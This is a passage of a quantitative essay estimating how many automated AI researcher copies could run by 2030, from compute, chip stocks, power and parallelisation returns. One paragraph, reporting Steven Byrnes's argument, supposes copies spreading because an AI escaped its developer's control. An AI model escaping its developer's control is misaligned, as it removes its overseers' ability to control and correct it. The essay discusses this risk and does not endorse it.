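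That tenfold difference applies when the training compute and the total number of parameters are both already known. For a future run, the developer would probably use the compute saved by sparsity to train a larger model on more data. If the developer still trains on 20 tokens per parameter but only a tenth of the parameters are active, the model gets 200 training tokens per active parameter, and the number of copies grows by a factor of the square root of 10, or about 3.2.

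Training on more data has the same effect. Chinchilla scaling gives the best model for a given amount of training compute, but a developer that expects to run a model heavily will prefer a smaller one trained for longer, because it needs less compute for each token it writes. Llama 3.1 405B was trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 40 tokens per parameter. Nobody knows how many tokens per parameter developers will use by 2030. Across Epoch AI's range for available data, the 2 × 10^29 FLOP run would give between 14 million and 690 million copies at training utilisation. A further tenfold increase in tokens per parameter, to 2,000, seems a reasonable middle case and multiplies the number of copies by another 3.2.

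Reinforcement learning complicates the count of training tokens. In this kind of training, the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely. The model writes most of the text it learns from, so multiplying the original dataset by three misses part of the compute. Dividing the total training compute by 2 FLOP per active parameter includes that part. If half the compute goes to reinforcement learning, only half is left for the ordinary training that determines the best size of the model. At the same ratio of tokens to parameters, the model would be smaller by a factor of 1.4, and the chips could run 1.4 times as many copies. The gain could be larger, because chips generating attempts run at the low utilisation of inference, so the developer would need more of them to reach the same total FLOP and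 could later use them all to run copies.

The largest correction is for the amount of reasoning each task needs. A copy writing 10 tokens a second produces 36,000 tokens an hour. If it needs 1 million new tokens to do research that takes a person one hour, it will take about 28 hours.

| Correction | Factor | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 28 million copies at 10 tokens a second |
| Utilisation of 10% instead of 40% | ÷ 4 | 7 million |
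| A tenth of the weights active | × 3.2 | 22 million |
| Ten times more training tokens per parameter | × 3.2 | 71 million |
| Half of training compute on reinforcement learning | × 1.4 | 100 million |
| 1 million tokens per task-hour | ÷ 28 | 3.6 million task-hours per hour |

The 100 million copies would do the work of 3.6 million copies at human speed, or about 15 million people working 40-hour weeks. The first five rows end within a factor of four of where they started, but this is a coincidence. A developer that trained on little data and served its model inefficiently could end up far below 28 million.

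The direct estimate from chips gives nearly six times as many task-hours an hour as the table. At 40% of their 8-bit peak, about 29 million H100e could complete the 2 × 10^29 FLOP run in 100 days. At the earlier central figure of 0.7 task-hours an hour per H100e, the same chips would complete about 20 million task-hours an hour. The difference comes entirely from the size of the model. The corrected example has 2.9 trillion active parameters, while the central figure of 10^18 FLOP per task-hour corresponds to a model with 500 billion.

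Training a model with only 500 billion active parameters in a run this large would take 33 quadrillion tokens of ordinary training data, well above the top of Epoch AI's range. A developer that put 2 × 10^29 FLOP into one model would therefore probably make it larger. The developer could still train a smaller model to imitate the large one and use it for most of the research, though the smaller model would be somewhat less capable.

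### What the published figures count

The published estimates look further apart than they are because they use different units. Holden Karnofsky's 2022 estimate is in copies running for about a year, not tokens. In his Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he assumed that the first AI able to do roughly everything a person can do at a computer would arrive around 2036, take 10^30 FLOP to train and need 10^14 FLOP/s to run. The training compute could then run one copy for 10^16 seconds (about 300 million years), or several hundred million copies for about a year each.

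That is a total amount of running time, so the number of copies running at once depends on how quickly the developer trained the model. Chips that did the training in 100 days could run 1.2 billion copies at once. The result also depends heavily on the compute needed to run each copy. Karnofsky took this figure from a report by Ajeya Cotra, which based it partly on the computation in the human brain. He used a tenth of the report's central estimate to match his assumption that such an AI would arrive fairly soon. With Cotra's central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s and a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, the same calculation gives about 6 million years of running time, a fiftieth of Karnofsky's total.

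*What will GPT-2030 look like?* (Steinhardt, 2023) starts from GPT-3, whose training compute was enough to generate 900 billion tokens, or about 3,400 years of work at the speed of human thought. It projects that the training compute of a 2030 model would be enough for 1.8 million years of work, with a range of 400,000 to 10 million. Steinhardt assumes that training would take no more than 1.2 years, so the same chips could run at least 1.5 million copies at human speed.

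This forecast of more than a million copies is separate from the prediction that they would run at five times human speed, though people sometimes combine the two. The same chips could run 1.5 million copies at human speed or, at best, 300,000 at five times human speed. They could run 1.8 million at that faster speed only if the developer had trained the model in 2.4 months.

Steinhardt's total is low mainly because he expected developers to run short of text. His 1.8 million years imply about 160 trillion training tokens, a fifth of the number in the 2 × 10^29 FLOP example. He was more optimistic about speed. He calculated that a developer could make each copy 25 times faster while losing only four fifths of total output. By the same rule, making copies 2.3 times faster would cut output by about a third, far less than the 14-fold drop in SemiAnalysis's Kimi tests.

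In 2023, Lukas Finnveden calculated that the world would always have enough compute to generate at least 23 million tokens a second from any model it could train, provided that models did not start learning much more from each training token. That would be enough to run 2.3 million copies at 10 tokens a second each.

Finnveden used the number to make a different argument, that the first systems to do more AI research than people could be very inefficient. There would be far more tokens each second than there are AI researchers, so AI could match the researchers' total output even if each token achieved much less than a second of human thought. With 10,000 researchers, there would be 2,300 tokens for every second of one researcher's time, or 8 million per task-hour.

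Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that developers would probably be able to run many millions of automated workers, perhaps 100 million human-equivalents, and soon afterwards to run them at more than 10 times human speed. He based this on the chips developers would have for inference, so his figure isn't strictly an estimate from training compute. He assumed that the cost per token of the best models would stay roughly constant as they improved, since GPT-4 cost less to use than GPT-3 had at its release. He also assumed that humans think at 100 tokens a minute. At Epoch AI's figure of about 500 a minute, the same output would match that of 20 million people.

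The most quoted version of this estimate comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he wrote that a developer could use the resources that trained a powerful AI to run "millions of instances" of it, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He wrote that this number matched the cluster sizes expected by about 2027. He repeated the claim in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He did not publish a calculation for the number of copies, and he based the speed on how fast models read and write a page of text, not on how fast they finish work.

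Stewart Hunter and Taylor tried several methods, and their results for 2030 ranged from 7,800 workers to 6.1 billion. The smallest numbers come from applying GPT-3's ratio of training compute to inference compute to every later model, the method they found least appealing. That ratio is three times GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens, so the method in effect assumes that the 2030 model is trained on no more text than GPT-3 was. The largest number comes from assuming that a token would take no more compute in 2030 than it did with GPT-4, even though the training run would be 9,000 times larger.

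Their calculation from chips is more useful as a check. It starts from an estimate that an H100 running GPT-4 produces 256 tokens a second. A model with 100 times as many parameters would produce about 2.6, so 102 million H100e would produce 260 million. That is very close to the shortcut's 280 million, though both calculations rely on Epoch AI's projections for scale and on Chinchilla scaling for the size of the model. The output would equal that of 20 million workers if a person is worth 13.3 tokens a second, or 225 million if a person is worth only the 1.2 of an average typist.

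| Estimate | Year | Published figure | What it counts | Total tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | 2022 | Several hundred million | Copies running for a year each | Not based on tokens |
| Steinhardt | 2023 | 1.5 million | Copies at human speed | 13 million |
| Finnveden | 2023 | At least 23 million | Tokens per second | 23 million |
| Aschenbrenner | 2024 | Perhaps 100 million | Human-equivalents | 170 million |
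| Amodei | 2024 | Millions | Copies at 10x to 100x | Not given |
| Stewart Hunter and Taylor, from chips | 2024 | 20 to 225 million | Human-equivalents in 2030 | 260 million |
| Run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, uncorrected | | 28 million | Copies at 10 tokens a second | 280 million |

Stewart Hunter and Taylor also averaged their estimates over all methods and years, which gave 2.8 billion, or 61 million without the ten highest and ten lowest. They then suggested multiplying by three because AI does not sleep, by four to include rival developers, and by two in case developers stopped training and used all their chips for inference, which makes 24 in total. The average covers training runs from 2025 to 2035, so it isn't a forecast for any particular year. Only the multiplier for sleep leaves the number of chips unchanged.

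### Which chips to count

When *Counting AGIs* appeared on the forum LessWrong, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected that the number of copies that could run on most of the world's chips was usually more relevant than the number that could run on the chips from one training run. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means an AI that can do virtually anything a human professional can.) A company whose AI could do any remote job could turn computing power directly into revenue, so it could outbid every other customer for cloud computing and use the profits to rent still more. If two such companies bid against each other, the cloud provider's chips would run AGIs whichever company won. Copies could also spread if someone stole the AI's weights or the AI escaped its developer's control.

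Stewart Hunter and Taylor argued that competition would prevent a developer from getting many extra chips, and that a government project would probably keep its AI on its own secure hardware. In the comments, Taylor replied that long-term contracts would tie up some of the world's computing capacity. He agreed that the developer could get more over time, but did not think it was obvious how fast. He expected only a few companies to be near the frontier, so counting them all would raise the total by a modest factor.

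Taylor also thought the early period might last a long time, for example if AI progress plateaued, governments imposed a pause, or a war cut off the supply of chips. Byrnes answered that these events would mostly delay better models and would do little to stop a company from renting existing chips to run the model it already had. He seems right, and the contracts are a better reason to expect a delay.

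The size of the error depends on whose workforce one wants to count. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a single frontier training run used about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing capacity. In the central case for 2030, the 29 million H100e used for the 2 × 10^29 FLOP training run would be about 5% of the world's 600 million, so counting only those chips would understate the number of copies the whole world could run by a factor of 20. For one developer with 120 million H100e, it would understate the maximum number of copies by a factor of four. If Byrnes is right about the bidding, the developer's share of the world's chips could rise well above 20% once its AI could do most remote work. The speed of that rise would depend on how soon other customers' contracts ran out or the developer could buy them out.

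## A worked estimate for 2030

The calculation can start with hardware that manufacturers are already making. Li and Bye estimate that the AI chips shipped from 2025 through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million copies of today's most capable models at once. Suppose one developer has 10% of those chips, about OpenAI's share at the end of 2025, and gives 10% of its own chips to automated researchers:

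33 million × 10% × 10% = 330,000 copies
171 million × 10% × 10% = 1.7 million copies

At half human speed, those copies would complete 165,000 to 855,000 task-hours every hour, matching the output of 690,000 to 3.6 million people working 40-hour weeks. The lower figure is about 70 times the roughly 10,000 people who do frontier AI research now. This comparison holds only if the models could do those researchers' work.

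The 10% workforce share is a placeholder. A developer might choose 1% if it needed nearly all its chips for experiments and training, or 50% if a shortage of researchers was limiting its progress.

### What has to be assumed about 2030

To extend the estimate to the end of 2030, we replace the chips shipped by 2027 with the low, central and high stocks of 220 million, 600 million and 1.2 billion H100e. We also need assumptions about how well the chips of 2030 will serve a given model, how large the models will be, and how many tokens they will use per task-hour.

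The chip stock is measured in H100e, so the estimate depends on how many copies each H100e can run. The first results for Nvidia's Rubin chips suggest that hardware alone won't raise that number. Nvidia lists 1,183,327 tokens a second for 72 Rubin chips running DeepSeek R1, an older open-weight model, and 2,705,130 for 288 GB300s. Each Rubin chip therefore produces 1.75 times as many tokens as a GB300, but it does about 3.3 times as much 4-bit arithmetic, so its output per H100e may be only about half as high.

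NVIDIA's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* claims a far bigger gain, with Rubin racks processing up to 30 times more tokens per megawatt than GB300 racks. NVIDIA made the measurements itself using SemiAnalysis's benchmark, and SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed them. The 30-fold gain also applies only at 160 tokens a second per user. A GB300 can probably serve very few users that fast, which would make the ratio much larger than at 50 tokens a second.

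Better software should recover some of the loss per H100e. Artificial Analysis saw improved configurations for DeepSeek V4 Pro appear almost daily after the model's release. In the central case, hardware and software changes cancel out, so an H100e serves as many copies of a given model in 2030 as it does now. Anywhere from half to three times as many seems plausible.

Model size is harder to predict. Frontier models have grown much more slowly than the compute used to train them, which has increased by a factor of 4 to 5 a year, according to Epoch AI. Models would have doubled in size every year if developers had split that growth evenly between larger models and more data. But GPT-4 had 1.76 trillion parameters in 2023, by a widely repeated estimate, and Kimi K3 has only 2.8 trillion in 2026. The central case therefore keeps the model at 500 billion active parameters, which is within the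 range of guesses for today's leading models. The low end of the estimate is 160 billion and the high end is 1.6 trillion.

The central case assumes 1 million new tokens per task-hour, with a range from 300,000 to 3 million. This is high compared with office work. Agents doing an analyst's job use roughly 0.5 million to 70 million tokens, including cached tokens, for eight hours of human work, with a middle value of about 12 million. If a tenth of those tokens are new, the middle value is 150,000 new tokens per task-hour and the top is nearly 900,000. At the same ratio, research at 1 million new tokens per task-hour would use 80 million tokens, including cached tokens, for eight hours of human work.

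There are reasons to expect research to need that many tokens. An eight-hour task usually needs more planning, context and backtracking than eight separate one-hour tasks, and the jobs that companies have already given to agents are probably those that need the fewest tokens. Still, if research needed no more tokens than an analyst's work, the central estimate would be several times too low.

### The estimate

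With those assumptions, each H100e runs about one copy at half human speed. A leading developer with 20% of the central stock that gives 10% of its chips to automated researchers would have:

600 million H100e × 20% × 10% × 1 copy per H100e = 12 million copies
12 million copies × 0.5 = 6 million task-hours per hour
6 million × 4.2 = 25 million full-time-worker equivalents

The table gives the central estimate for each group of chips, with the low and high chip stocks in brackets.

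| Chips running automated researchers | Copies | Serial speed | Full-time-worker equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the chips in the world | 600 million (220 million to 1.2 billion) | 0.5x | 1.3 billion (460 million to 2.5 billion) |
| All of one leading developer's | 120 million (44 to 240 million) | 0.5x | 250 million (92 to 500 million) |
| 50% of the developer's | 60 million (22 to 120 million) | 0.5x | 126 million (46 to 250 million) |
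| 10% of the developer's | 12 million (4.4 to 24 million) | 0.5x | 25 million (9.2 to 50 million) |
| 1% of the developer's | 1.2 million (440,000 to 2.4 million) | 0.5x | 2.5 million (920,000 to 5 million) |

The United States had 135 million full-time workers in 2024, according to Stewart Hunter and Taylor, so a developer that used half its chips this way would have nearly as much labour as those workers combined. In the low case, even 1% of its chips would do as many hours of work as 920,000 people, about 90 times the current number of frontier researchers.

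The central figure of 12 million copies is 16 times the middle of the 2027 range, about 750,000. Growth in the chip stock accounts for a factor of about seven, and the developer's larger share accounts for a factor of two. The small remainder comes from rounding the number of copies per H100e up to one.

### Which inputs matter most

Each row below changes one input and leaves the others at their central values, starting from 25 million full-time-worker equivalents.

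| Input | Range | Full-time-worker equivalents | Spread | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workforce share | 1% to 50% | 2.5 to 126 million | 50-fold | Copies |
| New tokens per task-hour | 3 million to 300,000 | 8.4 to 84 million | 10-fold | Serial speed |
| Active parameters | 1.6 trillion to 160 billion | 7.9 to 79 million | 10-fold | Copies |
| Copies of a given model per H100e | Half to three times today's | 13 to 76 million | 6-fold | Copies |
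| World chip stock | 220 million to 1.2 billion H100e | 9.2 to 50 million | 5.5-fold | Copies |
| Developer's share of the stock | 10% to 30% | 13 to 38 million | 3-fold | Copies |

The workforce share has the widest spread of any single row, but the developer chooses it, so it isn't an unknown in the same sense. Tokens per task-hour and active parameters together determine the compute per task-hour. Moving both from the high end of their ranges to the low end raises the estimate 100-fold, from about 2.5 million to 250 million full-time workers. Compute per task-hour is therefore the biggest unknown, much more uncertain than the number of chips.

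Taking the worst value of every input except the workforce share gives 240,000 full-time workers, and taking the best gives 2.4 billion. All five inputs are very unlikely to be at the same extreme. If they vary independently, we can combine their ranges by adding the squares of their widths on a logarithmic scale and taking the square root, which gives a 70-fold range, from about 3 million to 200 million workers.

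Knowing the 2030 chip stock exactly would narrow that range only to 48-fold, while knowing the tokens per task-hour exactly would narrow it to 35-fold. The inputs also aren't fully independent. For example, a developer with more chips than expected would probably train a larger model, so an error in one input could partly cancel an error in the other.

### Fewer, faster copies

The developer could use the same 12 million H100e to run faster or slower copies. In the table below, the rows for faster copies use the proportions SemiAnalysis measured when GB300s ran Kimi's K2 models at 63, 103 and 143 tokens a second per user. The row for slower copies uses the earlier calculation for Kimi K2.6, which used Epoch AI's measurements of bandwidth and delay.

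| Setting | Copies | Serial speed | Full-time-worker equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many copies as fit in memory | 74 million | 0.12x | 38 million |
| Central estimate | 12 million | 0.5x | 25 million |
| 1.6 times as fast | 1.2 million | 0.8x | 4.2 million |
| 2.3 times as fast | 380,000 | 1.1x | 1.8 million |

Speeding the copies up to human speed reduces the developer's total output by more than nine tenths. None of these settings comes close to the 50x speed that AI 2027 forecast. The exact numbers could easily be wrong for a frontier model in 2030, because the trade-off depends on the model's size and how many chips share it.

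A developer could run its copies at different speeds. It could use 11 million H100e to run 11 million copies at 0.5x and the last million to run about 32,000 copies at 1.1x. Total output would fall by only 8%, and the fast copies could do the work that others were waiting for.

### Checking against electricity

A check based on electricity does not rely on the forecast of how many chips companies will buy. AI is projected to need 315 GW of power at the end of 2030. Dividing by 2.5 to account for overheads leaves 126 GW for the chips themselves.

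In the first AgentPerf results, GB300 racks served 61,400 copies of DeepSeek V4 Pro per megawatt of chip power:

126,000 MW × 61,400 copies per MW ≈ 7.7 billion copies

By Li and Bye's figures, a copy of a frontier model takes 11 to 58 times as much hardware, so the same power could run 130 million to 700 million frontier copies. The chips of 2030 will also be more efficient than GB300s. If they are two years newer on average and efficiency improves 40% a year, they will do about twice as much computation per watt, which raises the range to 270 million to 1.4 billion copies. The central estimate of 600 million copies for the whole world is near the middle of that range.

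That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the central number of copies per H100e is partly based on Li and Bye's figures. The test also required only a slow speed, which Artificial Analysis gives as 20 tokens a second and NVIDIA as 30, while the central estimate assumes about 50.

The tests of Kimi K3 avoid both problems. A GB300 seems able to run one or two copies of that model at 50 tokens a second, and in AgentPerf each GB300 drew about 940 watts, which is roughly 1,070 to 2,140 copies per megawatt. With 126,000 MW and the same doubling for newer chips, the world could run 270 million to 540 million copies. This range doesn't depend on Li and Bye's ratio, and it is somewhat below the central estimate but well within its uncertainty.

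A less efficient fleet would lower these results. *AA-AgentPerf and the Infrastructure Bottleneck* (2026) lists 21,053 copies per megawatt for the B300 in a single server, about a third of the figure for the GB300 rack. The figure for AMD's MI355X is 3,551, although Artificial Analysis built that configuration itself and expects large improvements. If the average chip in 2030 were also about a third as efficient as the best rack, the first power estimate would drop to between 90 million and 480 million copies.

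According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*, AgentPerf's main result is now total throughput, including cached input, instead of the number of agents. Anyone repeating this check with newer results would overstate the number of agents many times over if they divided that throughput by the tokens an agent writes.

### Checking against token output and training compute

Epoch AI also estimated how many tokens the world's newest Nvidia chips could produce. At the end of 2025 there were 1.9 million GB200s and 1.5 million GB300s, equal to about 8.5 million H100e. Running Kimi K2.6, they could generate between 500 million and 20 billion output tokens a second, depending on how much input each request had. That is 59 to 2,400 tokens a second per H100e.

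The central estimate, with one copy per H100e writing about 50 tokens a second, is just below the bottom of that range, 59. The bottom is the right comparison because it applies to requests with 128,000 tokens of input, the closest to a researcher's long sessions. It may be too low for Kimi K2.6, because Epoch AI counted all that input as new. But a frontier model would probably be larger than Kimi K2.6 and produce fewer tokens per chip.

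With all its corrections, the training-compute shortcut gives 0.12 task-hours an hour per H100e, compared with 0.5 in the central estimate. At that rate, the developer's 12 million H100e would do the work of about 6 million full-time workers instead of 25 million.

The shortcut uses a model with 2.9 trillion active parameters instead of 500 billion, which more than accounts for the gap. A developer would probably prefer to do most of the work with a smaller model trained to imitate its largest one, because the developer could run about six times as many copies.

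The uncorrected shortcut and the central estimate both give about one copy per H100e. But the shortcut's copies process only 10 tokens a second, so at 1 million new tokens per task-hour they would do about a fourteenth of the work.

### Errors that spoil these estimates

Most mistakes in this kind of calculation multiply the answer by a recognisable factor, which makes them easier to find.

Using a chip's peak speed in place of its achieved speed usually inflates the result about tenfold. An H100's peak is 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. If each task-hour takes 10^18 FLOP, a chip running at that speed would complete seven task-hours an hour instead of 0.7. Converting the answer back into tokens reveals the error, because one H100e would have to process nearly 2,000 new tokens a second with a model of 500 billion active parameters.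 In its comparison with real tests, Epoch AI found that chips reached 65% of peak arithmetic speed, but only when arithmetic, not memory, was the limit.

Mixing number formats typically throws an estimate off by a factor of two or four. Dividing a Rubin chip's 4-bit speed by the H100's 8-bit peak gives 25 H100e. Scaling up from the GB300, which counts as 2.5 H100e and has about 30% of Rubin's 4-bit speed, gives only about 8. If a chip's H100e rating rises far more from one generation to the next than its speed at any single precision, the estimate has probably mixed formats.

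Counting speed twice can cause a much larger error. An estimate based on total tokens already includes the speed of each copy, so multiplying the resulting number of workers by how fast they think counts that speed again. A similar mistake is to combine the number of slow copies with the speed of fast ones. In the central case, the developer can run 12 million copies at 0.5x or 380,000 at 1.1x. Multiplying 12 million by 1.1 gives about 13 million task-hours an hour, roughly 30 times what the chips could complete at the faster setting. Readers can check an estimate by comparing the total tokens per second the claimed workforce would need with what the chips can produce at that speed.

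Confusing a 40-hour work week with the 168 hours in a full week can make an estimate 4.2 times too high or too low. Li and Bye's upper figure of 700 million workers already assumes that copies run nonstop, so multiplying it by 4.2 again for nights and weekends gives 2.9 billion, which is too high. Counting a copy that runs nonstop at human speed as one employee gives an estimate that is too low, because the copy does the work of 4.2 employees. Dividing the number of full-time-worker equivalents by 4.2 should always give the task-hours completed per hour.

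The hardest error to spot is assuming that a model cheap enough to run in huge numbers today could do the job of a future researcher. 01.me calculated how many digital employees a fixed amount of money could support, and got about 310 million with DeepSeek V3.2 but only 5.2 million with Claude Opus 4.6. It marked the larger number as coming from a model that isn't capable enough. Checking the arithmetic won't catch this error, because every step can be right for the model tested. One has to ask whether anyone has seen that model do the work. For AI research as a whole, Epoch AI's answer in October 2026 was "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise".

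## What additional parallel copies are worth

In the central case for 2030, a leading developer that gave a tenth of its chips to automated researchers would run 12 million copies at half human speed. They would complete 6 million task-hours an hour, about 2,500 times the output of the roughly 10,000 people who do frontier AI research now. Research would speed up by less than that, even if every copy were as good as those people, because many copies would repeat each other's work and many would be waiting for results.

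The usual way to allow for this is to put an exponent on the number of copies:

effective labour = serial speed × copies^λ

One unit of effective labour is one copy working alone at human speed. The exponent λ (lambda) on the number of copies lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 1, doubling the copies doubles the labour. At λ = 0.5, doubling the labour takes four times as many copies. Speed has no exponent because a fast copy finishes one step before it chooses the next, so it is less likely to duplicate work.

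Take two workforces that each complete 50 million task-hours an hour, with λ = 0.5:

1 million copies at 50x: 50 × 1,000,000^0.5 = 50,000
50 million copies at 1x: 1 × 50,000,000^0.5 ≈ 7,000

The faster workforce is worth seven times as much, although both do the same number of hours of work.

The formula also gives a fairer comparison with today's researchers. People who work 40 hours of a 168-hour week have an average speed of 0.24x, so 10,000 of them, treated as one team, supply 0.24 × 100 = 24 units. The 12 million copies supply about 1,700 units, roughly 70 times as much. At λ = 0.2, the copies would supply only 9 times as much as the researchers.

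λ also affects how a developer should run its chips, because serving more copies on the same chips slows each copy down. The table applies the formula to the four settings worked out earlier for 12 million H100e. Only numbers in the same column can be compared.

| Copies | Serial speed | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74 million | 0.12x | 4.5 | 1,000 | 8.9 million |
| 12 million | 0.5x | 13.0 | 1,700 | 6.0 million |
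| 1.2 million | 0.8x | 13.2 | 880 | 960,000 |
| 380,000 | 1.1x | 14.4 | 680 | 420,000 |

The central setting of 12 million copies is best for any λ between about 0.23 and 0.78. The developer should run fewer, faster copies if λ is below that range, and as many as fit in memory if it is above.

The 0.5 is only an example, and nobody has measured λ well. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the rate of AI progress as proportional to research output raised to the power λ, but historical data cannot separate λ from other unknowns, such as how quickly ideas get harder to find. That model also applies the exponent to total research output, including the part that comes from speed. Under that definition, the two workforces in the example would both be worth about 7,000 units, so a value of λ from one model can't simply be used in another.

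### Why each extra copy adds less

Some research steps have to happen in order, and extra copies can't shorten the time they take. A researcher often can't design the second experiment before seeing the result of the first.

Copies may also choose the same ideas. Suppose there are a million equally promising ideas and each copy picks one at random to test. A million copies would test about 630,000 of them and 12 million would test nearly all, so twelve times as many copies would test only 1.6 times as many ideas. A shared list of who is working on what would prevent most of this duplication, at least while there are enough good ideas for every copy.

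But keeping such a list useful takes work. If each of the 12 million copies wrote a 100-token summary of its findings every day, the summaries would total 1.2 billion tokens. A copy that works at half human speed and uses 1 million new tokens per task-hour processes about 12 million a day, so it would need 100 days to read one day's summaries. The workforce would need layers of copies to condense, filter and assign work, and each layer would lose some information.

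Identical copies also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each checker overlooks one flaw in ten. Two checkers whose mistakes are independent would both overlook a given flaw 1% of the time, but two copies with the same blind spots would both overlook it nearly 10% of the time.

There is some evidence that even different models make the same errors. Toloka's *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move* reports that when models from two laboratories both failed a task, they shared at least one identical error 71% of the time, against a baseline of 30%. Toloka sells AI evaluation services, and its tasks involved company policies, not research. Still, copies of a single model probably share more errors than models from rival companies do.

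### The case for valuing copies highly

There is a reasonable argument that λ is close to 1 for automated researchers. Suppose a laboratory could clone its best engineer. The clones would start with the same knowledge, but they could work on different problems, read different papers and soon know different things, as human researchers do. The thousandth clone would also be as good as the first, whereas a laboratory that keeps hiring from a limited pool of talent has to accept weaker candidates.

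If adding people to human research has had diminishing returns partly because later recruits were weaker, then a λ estimated from human history seems too low for copies. Two clones of an engineer could probably do close to twice the work of one, and ten could do close to ten times as much. This would not hold for a laboratory made up entirely of one engineer's clones, because nobody would notice what that engineer always misses, and science corrects itself largely through disagreement between people who think differently.

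Optimistic forecasts rely more on large numbers of automated researchers than on an exact value of λ. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that soon after AI can do all AI research, developers could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. It concludes that progress would therefore be much faster than today. Even λ = 0.5 is consistent with that conclusion, since it gives a 70-fold increase in effective labour.

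### A ceiling on useful copies

With any λ above zero, a developer can get any amount of effective labour by adding enough copies. Trammell (2026), Epoch AI's head of economics, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this is implausible. He gives the example of trying to raise a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could double it in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, put them in place and test them, probably over several rounds.

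Trammell's model therefore adds a second input, "parallelization technology", which covers everything that lets researchers divide up work, carry it out at the same time and combine the results. An accurate simulator of the robot factory would be one example, since engineers could test many changes at once without stopping the line. Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate several AI agents on one project, are another. Whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for using them together, sets the effective research input:

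effective research input = the smaller of (raw research input, what can usefully work in parallel)

Suppose a laboratory's tools could coordinate at most 1 million copies (an invented figure). The other 11 million in the central estimate would add nothing until the tools improved. Without that limit, and with λ = 0.5, going from 1 million to 12 million copies would raise effective labour 3.5-fold.

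The ceiling matters most for whether AI research could speed itself up indefinitely, with better algorithms allowing more copies, which find still better algorithms. Trammell distinguishes three cases:

| How fast parallelization technology improves | Result once AI does all the research |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as effective research inputs grow | Progress accelerates as in the standard models |
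| Faster than the technological frontier, but slower than research inputs | Progress still accelerates, but more slowly |
| Only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth | Growth may be faster, but does not keep accelerating |

If the quality of AI algorithms has historically grown more slowly than the inputs to research, neither Trammell's model nor the standard ones predict that self-improvement on fixed inputs will take off. If it has grown faster, the standard models predict an explosion, but in Trammell's model the result also depends on how readily research on coordination raises the ceiling.

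Trammell thinks automated researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with the same context and share code and experiment logs without years of training, which could produce a large one-time jump in the number that can work together. But today's copies vary much less in their thinking than human teams do, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers may eventually make teams of copies more varied than human teams.

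The argument that there must be a ceiling is convincing, but nobody knows whether it lies at ten thousand copies or ten billion, and Trammell says this part of the question has barely been studied. One proposed test would give larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as making a small language model called NanoGPT train more efficiently, and measure how far each group gets in a fixed time. Fixing the time would help separate the effect of adding agents from the effect of ideas running out. The experiment would also give a first estimate of λ.

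### Waiting for experiments

AI research depends unusually heavily on experiments, and a faster researcher doesn't make an experiment run faster. Each step of a training run starts from the weights the previous step produced. More chips allow more runs side by side, but Trammell points out that shortening each run requires technological advances such as faster chips.

If experiments take up a fraction w of a project's time, and the rest of the work goes s times as fast, then

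speed-up = 1 ÷ (w + (1 − w) ÷ s)

If a project spends half its time waiting, researchers working at 30 times human speed (30x) would make it go 1.9 times as fast, and even faster researchers could never make it go more than twice as fast. A project that spends a tenth of its time waiting would go 7.7 times as fast at 30x and 8.5 times as fast at 50x, the speed in AI 2027. Waiting also makes slow copies less of a handicap. If half of a person's project is waiting, a copy at 0.5x would take 1.5 times as long as the person instead of twice as long.

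Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewer asked them to imagine each employee at their company replaced by 30 copies with the same skills but thinking 30 times as fast, which would give the company 900 times as much cognitive labour. The company would have extra chips to run the copies, and its other computing power would keep growing at its recent rate. Each researcher picked a past project that had lasted at least a month and estimated how much faster it would have gone, then estimated how much faster AI progress as a whole would be.

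| Researcher | Speed-up of own project | AI progress as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5x | 3 years' progress in 2; 10 years' in 4 to 5; 30 years' in 10 |
| 2 | 2x to 10x | 5 years' progress in 18 months |
| 3 | 8x to 11x, possibly far more | 60 years' progress in 3 |
| 4 | 10x | 3 years' progress in under 4 months; 10 years' in 3 to 4 |
| 5 | No figure | 3 years' progress in 1; 10 years' in 1 to 2 |

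Forethought summarises the answers as an overall pace 2 to 20 times today's. Most of the researchers said the main obstacle was the time experiments take to run, and one said their company already had experiments waiting for chips. By the formula above, if researchers working at 30x speed make a project 1.5x faster, about two thirds of the original project time was unavoidable waiting. If they make it 10x faster, only about 7% was.

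They disagreed most about how far better researchers could reduce the waiting. Estimates of how much the experimental work would gain if experiments never had bugs ranged from 5% to fivefold. Estimates of the gain from running experiments at smaller scale wherever possible ranged from 5% to tenfold. Smaller experiments save a lot of computing time, but some methods only work at large scale. One researcher gave the example of training on human feedback, which works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-2.

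One interviewee worried that copies might "just create more work for each other" by having to review each other's code, as happens when a company adds engineers to a project.

The interviews allow a rough check on λ. If progress grew in proportion to total labour raised to a power, a 900-fold increase in labour that sped up progress 2 to 20 times would imply a power of 0.10 to 0.44. That power reflects both duplicated work and waiting for experiments, so λ, which measures only duplication, should be higher. The estimate rests on guesses made in 2024 by five people. Forethought found them through its authors' professional networks and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly quick progress.

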